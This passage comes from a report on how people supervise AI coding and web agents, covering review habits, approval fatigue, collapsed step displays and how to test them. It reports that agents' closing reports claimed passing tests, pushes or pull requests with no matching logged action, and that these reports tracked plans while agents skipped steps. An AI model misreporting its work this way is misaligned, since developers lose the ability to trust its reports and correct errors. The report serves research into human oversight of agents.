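Each of these four methods replaces a laborious check with an easier one. Tests are probably the best, because running them produces evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account, but they catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. A quick look misses many errors because they don't look odd, as the Magentic-UI studies found. One developer used a quick look to confirm that the agent's work matched its stated reasons. Another asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data flowed through a large change. Both checks could reveal confused work, but they relied on text or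 a diagram that the agent had produced.

The most worrying rule of thumb is to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects, because people use it where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when their answers agreed, but agreement is useful evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

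Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Developers said that agents produced a lot of code, which they understood less well than code they had written themselves. When they asked an agent to fix one problem, they often had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. The interviews don't show how many errors the shortcuts missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers, and people may describe their checking as more orderly than it is.

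A larger survey found broadly similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), about 200 developers said how they review code written by agents:

| Way of reviewing | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Compare the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspect the lines that changed | 56% |
| Try to understand the approach | 53% |
| Rely on automated tests or checks | 38% |
| Ask another developer | 21% |
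| Use another AI tool | 12% |

Only 20% of the developers recorded or audited the agent's actions. Relying on tests was less common than the interviews suggested, perhaps because many projects lack good tests. About half (51%) found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents produce. Both figures reflect opinions about reviewing, so they don't measure how many errors the developers missed.

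### Attention during one task

Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers at a large company in the Philippines. Their experience ranged from less than a year to more than ten years. Each used Cline, a coding agent, to write a script that would find a particular Excel file and copy its data into a new one. Cline proposed a plan, and once the engineer was satisfied, it wrote and ran the code. The engineers then answered questions without being able to look back at the work.

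The four engineers paid most attention during planning. Three read the plan and the conversation carefully, while the fourth skimmed. Once Cline started writing and running code, two engineers looked away from the laptop. One of the others responded to the results with the remark that gave the paper its title. At the end, they judged the work mainly by the Excel file and paid little attention to the script. None could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did.

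Catalan and colleagues find this decline concerning, but some of it may have been sensible. The engineer who wasn't going to read everything still noticed inconsistencies in the output and had Cline correct them. Opening the Excel file was a quick check that could reveal an error in the result, while counting functions would not have helped. But the file couldn't show whether the script would handle unusual data or contained something malicious, so a developer who planned to reuse the script would have had more reason to read the code.

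The researchers blame the amount of text for the drop in attention. That is plausible, but people may also look away because they have nothing to do until the agent finishes. The study covered four people, one task and one display, so it can't separate these explanations.

Attention is also hard to observe. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), Catalan and colleagues studied screen recordings of ten developers using a coding agent. They warn that an active window or a scrolling page doesn't prove that anyone is reading. A person can also read without touching the mouse. Eye tracking would help, and the researchers plan to use it in later work.

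### What agents put in their closing reports

Someone who looks away while an agent works may come back to find only its final message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such messages with agents' plans and actions. They used sessions from SWE-chat, a collection that developers recorded while working on their own projects. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The surrounding software automatically logged the agent's actions in every session, and in most sessions the agent also wrote a closing report.

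A language model divided the plans and reports into separate statements. Fixed rules then matched statements in the reports to logged actions, for example when both named the same file. The model handled the cases the rules couldn't settle.

The finding that reports mention only about one action in eleven overstates how much they leave out. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover no more than 7% of the actions. If an agent edited the same file six times and reported the edit once, the method would count five edits as omitted.

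The researchers also asked a model to reconstruct the types of action in each log from the report alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reconstructions scored an average of 0.20. This measure also penalises brevity, so any report short enough to be useful would do badly on both measures. For example, if the model listed four actions correctly and the log contained 59, the score would be (2 × 4) / (4 + 59), or about 0.13.

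Whether the claims are true matters more. To test the model's judgement, the researchers took 99 claims that it had assessed and checked by hand whether any logged action supported them. The model had accepted 66 of the claims, but the human check found no support for 37 of those. Some examples were stark:

| Claim in the agent's report | What the log contained |
|---|---|
| All tests pass | Searches through test files, but no test run |
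| Changes pushed to the shared copy of the code | File edits and a status check, but no push |
| Pull request created (a proposal to merge changes) | Inspection of an automated check, but no command to create the request |

Because the model was so lenient, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions from its overall estimate that 35% of claims lacked support. The human check found no support for 63 of the 99 claims, but that isn't an estimate for all reports, because the researchers sampled only claims that the simple rules couldn't match and deliberately drew them from each type of verdict the model gave. An unsupported claim may also be true, for instance if the tests had passed in an earlier session.

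Even so, the examples undermine the developers' rules of thumb. Someone who treats passing tests as proof needs to know that the tests ran. A reader who can see the commands could discover that none of them ran a test, although a missing step is hard to notice in a list of 59 actions. A reader who sees only "All tests pass" has to run the tests themselves or trust the agent's report.

Checking the plan instead of the work has a similar problem. In sessions with a recoverable plan, agents skipped an average of 28% of the planned steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the report tended to follow the plan rather than the actions. When it does, a reader who compares the report with the plan will find that they agree, even if the agent skipped steps.

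An agent that departs from its plan isn't necessarily making a mistake. Sessions in which the agent strayed further from its plan were no more likely to end with the developer changing or removing the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). But this measure leaves out problems developers didn't notice, and developers also change code for other reasons.

Reports left out 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later corrected the code. This difference is statistically significant, although according to the paper's abstract the share of actions mentioned didn't depend on later corrections. The difference is still far too small to help a user decide which reports to distrust.

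### Approvals and interruptions

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked most users by default to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Users start 25% of interactive sessions in a mode that doesn't ask for permission.

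The 97% figure says little about how carefully people check, since most requests are probably harmless and an attentive user would approve those too.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. This fits the interviews and the Cline study, in which people also concentrated on planning. However, a plan contains more to disagree with than a routine command, and users can reject a workable plan because they prefer another approach.

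Anthropic also reports an experiment in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. At some point in each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, an overreliance rate of 86%. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

That fall may reflect growing fatigue, or the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. The testers also worked in a specially built environment, with none of their own files at risk. They might have been more careful at work, although they knew during the test that someone was evaluating them.

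Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product. On 14 August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode a program, rather than the user, reviews each action. The program blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment, but Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands it would have blocked by mistake. Without that figure, readers can't tell how well the program distinguishes harmful commands from harmless ones, because a program that blocked everything would score 100%.

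Anthropic's data from real sessions show a difference in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

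People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users of Claude Code before auto mode existed.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which newer users approve actions one by one, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less favourable, saying that experienced users give the agent more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still did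 not interrupt about 91% of turns.

Catching an error is only one reason people interrupt an agent. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they step in with context or a correction in only about 3% of turns. But a typical turn lasts around 45 seconds, so there may be little to correct in many of them.

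Some of the increase may also come from how approval works. A user who approves each action can say no when the agent asks, but a user who approves everything automatically has to interrupt the agent to stop it. People who reach hundreds of sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so the comparison doesn't show that experience itself changed anyone's behaviour.

None of these figures measures how often users open the details of an agent's actions. Software could easily count this, and the count would be more useful than approval rates for judging displays of an agent's steps.

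### When Claude Code hid its file names

In early 2026, Claude Code stopped listing by default the files it read and the patterns it searched for. Instead, it showed summaries such as "Read 3 files" or "Searched for 1 pattern". Release notes from January, reproduced in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.20*, mention "collapsed read/search groups". On 20 March, according to Anthropic's release notes, the company also began grouping requests to connected outside services into one line naming the service. Users could press Ctrl+O to see more.

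Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, explained the change on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. He wrote that early versions could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but newer ones often ran for minutes, hours or days. The output from long runs could overwhelm people, especially in a text-only terminal, which has little room for layout. The team wanted to show the most relevant information first and let users open the rest. It had tried the design internally for over a month, and Cherny said most users preferred it, though he gave no figures.

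Many commenters objected that the display hid the detail they used most. One, a chief technology officer, explained that words such as "payment" appear in unrelated parts of a large company's code, so the agent often starts in the wrong place. He wanted to see which files it was reading in the first three seconds, and then turn to other work. Another asked what use it was to know that the agent had read two files.

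These users weren't asking for a full record. A file name and the number of files each take only a moment to read, but only the name can reveal a mistake before the agent builds on it. People in the controlled studies mostly judged finished work, so the studies provide little evidence about such early checks.

The change caused a different problem for a commenter who uses a screen reader, which reads on-screen text aloud. This person has to hear every line in order and can't skip unneeded details the way sighted users can. They said the new design made them choose between no information and all of it.

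Cherny conceded that the team had "missed the mark for a subset of our users". The team kept the folded display as the default but greatly reduced what the existing "verbose" setting showed. That setting now displayed file names without the agent's reasoning, and Cherny promised that the next release would also remove most of the output from subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts. Some users still wanted a separate option for file names. Others said that verbose mode showed too much, or that its name did not describe what it now did.

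The thread is good evidence of how some users used file names, but not of how many did, since people who were happy with the change had less reason to comment. It also can't show whether users missed more errors afterwards. Comparing interruption rates before and after the change wouldn't settle that either, because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic, and a new model arrived at about the same time.

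Details can also disappear by accident. In January 2026, a user of Cursor, another coding tool, reported that file names vanished from the display once the agent had finished reading the files. The person who replied in the forum thread, *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, said this looked like a bug in the new version and promised to pass it on to be fixed.

A collapsed summary line can also be wrong. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the product's release notes, lists a fix for a bug that made commands that deleted or overwrote files appear in the summary as searches or reads. Users would have had little reason to expand that summary, because searching and reading don't normally change anything.

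## Choosing between expanded and collapsed steps

The most direct test would show people the same agent runs with the steps either expanded or collapsed and count the wrong outputs they accept. Nobody appears to have run this test, so advice on which display to use depends on related experiments and a good deal of inference.

### Hiding the answer or hiding the evidence

The on-demand button in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues may look like evidence for collapsing steps, since a collapsed display also hides something until the reader clicks.

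However, the button hid both the AI's answer and its explanation, so participants could form their own view before asking for the AI's. A collapsed trace hides only the evidence, so someone who asks about aquarium passes sees the agent's figure before deciding whether to look at the steps behind it. By then the figure may already have anchored their judgment, and accepting it takes no effort.

The experiment also has no clear result for the button alone, which Buçinca and colleagues had expected to be only "a light form" of forcing.

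Kim and colleagues' experiment with links is a closer match to collapsed steps, because participants could see the answer but had to click to see the evidence. Most never opened a link, so a designer who collapses an agent's steps should expect many users to leave them collapsed.

A designer applying Buçinca and colleagues' idea to an agent would have to hold back the agent's answer, perhaps until the user had made a rough estimate. That might suit an important purchase, but it would make little sense for a task the user delegated to avoid thinking about it.

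### A run of 40 steps

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. That length is realistic, since the coding agent that Yan and colleagues tested averaged about 38 tool calls per task on a set of real software problems. At step 23, the agent can't find the youth price and guesses it. The other 39 steps are fine, but the guess makes the final figure wrong.

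An expanded display shows all 40 steps, which take 10 minutes to read at 15 seconds each. Another display lists five requirements for a right answer, each linked to its evidence. Checking them takes 100 seconds, at 20 seconds each. A third display shows only "40 steps completed", which takes no time to check but doesn't show whether the answer is right.

The user doesn't know that this run contains an error. As in the earlier example, assume that 20% of the agent's answers are wrong (p) and that a missed error costs 30 minutes of rework (L). The chances of catching an error (d) are also invented:

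| Display | d | p × d × L | c | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 steps | 0.95 | 5.7 minutes | 10 minutes | No |
| Five linked requirements | 0.8 | 4.8 minutes | 1.7 minutes | Yes |
| "40 steps completed" | 0 | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | There is nothing to check |

Reading all the steps catches the most errors but takes more time than it saves in rework. It would save time overall if a missed error wasted more than about 53 minutes. It would save more time than reading the list of requirements only if a missed error wasted more than about 4.6 hours. This threshold is higher because reading all the steps takes 8.3 minutes longer than reading the list and raises the chance of catching an error by only 15 percentage points.

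The bare line takes almost no time to read, but a user who relies on it spends an average of six minutes per run on rework. Letting the user expand the line doesn't help much if it opens to all 40 steps, because the check then takes 10 minutes again and the user can't tell from the line that this run needs it.

The list does well here because we assumed it exposes the error. Suppose instead that its five requirements cover the right aquarium, the number of visits, the adult price, the pass price and the arithmetic. The user spends 100 seconds (1.7 minutes) confirming all five and doesn't notice that the youth price was guessed. For this error d is zero, so the check prevents nothing.

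In general, d is the share of errors that the list exposes multiplied by the chance that a reader notices an exposed error. If readers notice 80% of exposed errors, the check pays as long as the list exposes more than about 35% of them. So even a rather incomplete list can be worth reading. The danger is that users will be too confident after reading it:

| Errors the list exposes | d | Chance that the answer is wrong after the user finds no problem |
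|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8 | 5% |
| Half | 0.4 | 13% |
| None | 0 | 20% |

These figures assume that readers never reject a correct answer. Users see the same five satisfied requirements in every row, so a user who thinks the remaining risk is 5% may skip a closer look when the risk is really 20%.

### Which steps to leave open

The inequality can also be applied to one step at a time. These numbers are again invented, and assume that each step takes 15 seconds to read:

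| Step | p | d | L | p × d × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the ticket page | 0.2% | 0.5 | 30 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Guessed the youth price | 30% | 0.9 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes |
| About to delete a folder | 1% | 0.9 | 10 hours | 5 minutes |

The first step isn't worth 15 seconds of the user's time, while the other two clearly are. A designer can't know the exact numbers, but they differ so much between kinds of step that rough guesses are often enough.

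Irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions, should stay expanded, and the user needs to see them before they happen. Magentic-UI asks for approval before such actions. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wanted to suggest an alternative at that point instead of just accepting or rejecting the action. Approval is only a partial safeguard, because most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command that appeared among routine requests. People might give each request more attention if they were asked less often, but that experiment didn't test this.

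Software can easily recognise a failure when a command returns an error. VibeTrace, for example, marks failures in red. But leaving every failure expanded could waste the reader's attention. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of the text that language models write while solving mathematics and science problems, found that most errors in individual steps had no effect on the final answer. Many were in lines of reasoning that the model later abandoned. If agents' actions are similar, it makes sense to leave a failure expanded when the agent hasn't recovered from it, and otherwise to mention it in the collapsed line. However, a failed command may matter more than an error in reasoning that the model abandons.

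Guesses and assumptions should stay expanded too, preferably next to the answer. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried out their list of requirements and assumptions, six of the 12 participants praised the assumptions and two used them to find errors. These results are encouraging but don't establish that showing assumptions reduces overreliance. An expert user in Yan and colleagues' study had an agent build a web page that suggested meals. The agent chose the colours and visual style without asking, and he found out only when he saw the finished page. No command had failed, so a display that highlighted only failures would not have warned him.

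Listing an agent's assumptions is difficult because a person or program first has to notice them. Magentic-UI consistently treated the user as a Washington resident when it looked up prices at a children's museum, but as a non-resident at the aquarium. The museum listed all its prices on one page, whereas the aquarium required visitors to tick a box to claim residency. The agent seems to have taken the easiest path on each website and may never have identified residency as a choice. Some participants reasonably suspected that a short list of assumptions was incomplete.

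Routine reading and searching steps are the best ones to collapse. In the web tasks that Zhang and colleagues analysed for HANSEL, a user needed only about three of every 12 steps to verify an answer. Software can group routine steps without understanding them, because it records whether each action was a search, a file edit or a command. But a routine action can still introduce an important error. If the agent reads prices on an unofficial website, the step looks like any other page visit, so the collapsed line has to name the website.

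### What the folded line should contain

For the aquarium task, the line for a collapsed step could read "Compared ticket and pass prices" or "Read 6 pages on the aquarium's website and 1 travel blog; youth price not found, estimate used". The longer line takes a few more seconds to read, but it gives the user two reasons to look further, since one source was a travel blog and the youth price is an estimate.

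A useful line would name the files or websites involved and report what the agent changed, what failed, and what it couldn't find. This is an inference from several sources. Claude Code users objected when the display replaced file names with a count, and the short red message in the apartment-price experiments helped people notice an odd apartment. Neither case was a controlled test of folded lines.

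The line is more reliable if it draws on the software's own log, rather than the agent's summary, for what the agent opened, changed or ran. In interviews by Yan and colleagues, 12 experienced users of coding agents doubted summaries written by the agents and preferred a record of observable actions. Their doubts seem justified, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reports of passing tests in sessions where no test was run.

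An accurate log can show that an agent clicked "add to cart" three times, but not whether the shop accepted all three items. The participant who ordered the Hawaiian pizza needed to see the cart itself. A log also doesn't record why the agent chose a particular price. The program that turns the log into a summary can also make mistakes, as when Claude Code labeled file-deleting commands as searches or reads.

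A sensible compromise is to take actions, names and failures from the log, show the final state of whatever the agent changed, and label any reasons or assumptions as the agent's own account. A program could also flag figures in the answer that don't appear on any page the agent opened. This would catch the guessed youth price, but it would also flag correctly calculated totals. It isn't yet known how users would respond to these warnings.

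### Why ticks are risky

Green ticks are attractive for a collapsed display because they take almost no time to read. But when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added ticks and other aids to Magentic-UI's trace, people accepted as many wrong answers as before and were more confident in them.

A warning about what the tick covers may not be enough. Dissanayake and colleagues gave programmers code that had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants still failed to fix the silent defect in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Every silent defect passed the checks, so the experiment can't show how confident people would have been without a passing result.

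Designers could replace a tick with the evidence. "Youth price: none found" takes little longer to read than a tick beside "Youth price", and it can't give the same false assurance. Where a mark is necessary, it could show whether software has tested the requirement or the agent merely claims to have met it. The display could also highlight only the uncertain requirements, as one Magentic-UI participant suggested. These alternatives are plausible but untested.

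### Who needs the full trace

Some users have good reasons to want every step open. An experienced programmer may see within a second that the agent is reading the wrong file, so for them c is low and d is high. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Everyone used the same interface, so the results show that expertise helps but not that experts need an expanded display.

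The case for expanded steps is stronger in debugging. Someone who already knows that a run has failed doesn't have to decide whether checking is worthwhile, and the cause could be in any step. People who distrust summaries also need a way to see the full steps.

But the full trace can be very long. *AgentStepper* (2026), a paper on a tool for debugging coding agents, cites average run lengths of between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens (word fragments), depending on the agent. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, that would take between 70 minutes and 60 hours to read. The totals may count some text more than once, because agents often send earlier material back to the model. Even so, an expanded display of such a run has to shorten something. The tool gives developers summaries along with the details.

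Long traces are also hard to follow. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described models' written reasoning as too long and repetitive, and had trouble following it when the model corrected itself or changed direction. In *ReTrace* (2025), 18 people understood reasoning traces better, and found them less work, when the display organised them visually. Better understanding should help people find errors, but it doesn't necessarily mean they will accept fewer wrong answers.

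*When the Chain Breaks* also found that some participants started with the model's plan, others looked for key assumptions, and others treated repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. These differences are a reason not to use a single fixed display. A folded display with good labels would let each of them open a different part. Users who often want file names or full commands should be able to keep those open by default without also getting pages of the agent's reasoning.

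For most people returning to a finished task, the evidence on balance favours collapsing routine steps and leaving exceptions expanded, rather than collapsing everything into a count of steps. The case for showing the names of files and websites as they come up is stronger while the agent is still working, because the user can stop a mistake before the agent builds on it.

### How to test a display

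A team that builds agents could test these recommendations on its own product. It would copy real runs that ended with a correct answer and plant one consequential error in each copy. The errors should include guessed values, skipped steps and poor sources, as well as visible failures. Each participant would see a given run only once, and different participants would see it in different displays.

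The team should also test with the summaries its software would produce. If a researcher writes them by hand and makes sure each one mentions the error, the test will miss the most dangerous case, in which the summary omits the error.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* shows a useful way to plant errors. The study put one error in each faulty trace and asked participants to identify the step containing it, which separates people who found the error from those who only suspected one. It also counted false alarms on correct traces. The false-alarm rate was 7.7% with plain step-by-step text and 20.8% with a format that split the problem into smaller ones, even though participants most often chose the second format as the best for locating errors. These rates are consistent with two false alarms in 26 judgements and five in 24, so the difference could easily be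 due to chance.

Four measurements matter most:

- the share of wrong outputs that people accept
- the share of right outputs that they reject
- the time they take
- their confidence, recorded separately for right and wrong outputs

Looking only at how people respond to wrong outputs could hide a benefit of explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while people rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The researchers caution that this doesn't show people got better at telling right advice from wrong, because the two changes did not differ significantly from each other.

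Asking people how thoroughly they checked would also help. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants rated themselves more thorough on tasks where they caught a silent defect (4.14 out of 5) than on tasks where they missed it (3.49), while their confidence barely differed.

The same experiment shows that the order of tasks can distort results. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first-round results. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The team should therefore randomise the order and save any feedback for the end. It also needs a variety of tasks, since success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks.

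A display that does better on one measure may do worse on another. The team can combine them into an average cost per run:

reading time + p × (share of wrong outputs accepted) × L + (1 − p) × (share of right outputs rejected) × R

Suppose that 20% of outputs are wrong and that rejecting a right output wastes 10 minutes. With an expanded display, people read for four minutes, accept 30% of wrong outputs and reject 10% of right ones. With a collapsed display, they read for one minute, accept 45% of wrong outputs and reject 5% of right ones. If a missed error wastes 30 minutes, the average total time per run, including reading and mistakes, is 6.6 minutes with the expanded display and 4.1 with the collapsed one. The expanded display takes less time overall once a missed error wastes more than about 113 minutes. The same product might therefore need different defaults for different kinds of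 task.

### How many judgements the test needs

In the study of three Magentic-UI summaries, people correctly judged 39% of wrong answers with the worst display and 65% with the best. Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, using the usual 5% significance level. If r₁ and r₂ are the shares of errors that people catch with each display, the number of wrong outputs that people must judge per display is approximately

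n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₂ − r₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. With r₁ = 0.39 and r₂ = 0.65,

n = 7.84 × (0.2379 + 0.2275) / 0.0676 ≈ 54

The Magentic-UI study had 23 such judgements per display. By the same approximation, it would have had only about a 45% chance of detecting the difference, even if it had tested each display on the same tasks.

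The 54 judgements must be independent, but one person's judgements are not, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. A common correction multiplies the total by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of wrong outputs each person judges and ρ measures how similar one person's judgements are. If each person judges four wrong outputs and ρ is 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6. The team then needs about 87 judgements from 22 people for each display.

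Participants also have to judge correct outputs. If half the outputs are wrong, each participant judges eight to see four wrong ones, but may become unusually suspicious. At a more realistic error rate of 20%, each participant has to judge 20 outputs, which takes 80 minutes at four minutes per output.

Detecting a smaller improvement, from 39% to 49%, takes far more data, about 380 independent judgements of wrong outputs per display. A team that wants to collapse its steps may only need to show that people don't catch many fewer errors that way. If people catch half of the errors with either display, ruling out a loss of more than 10 percentage points still takes about 310 judgements per display, with a one-sided 5% test and the same 80% chance of success. A study with a few dozen judgements could find no significant difference even if there were a loss of that size.
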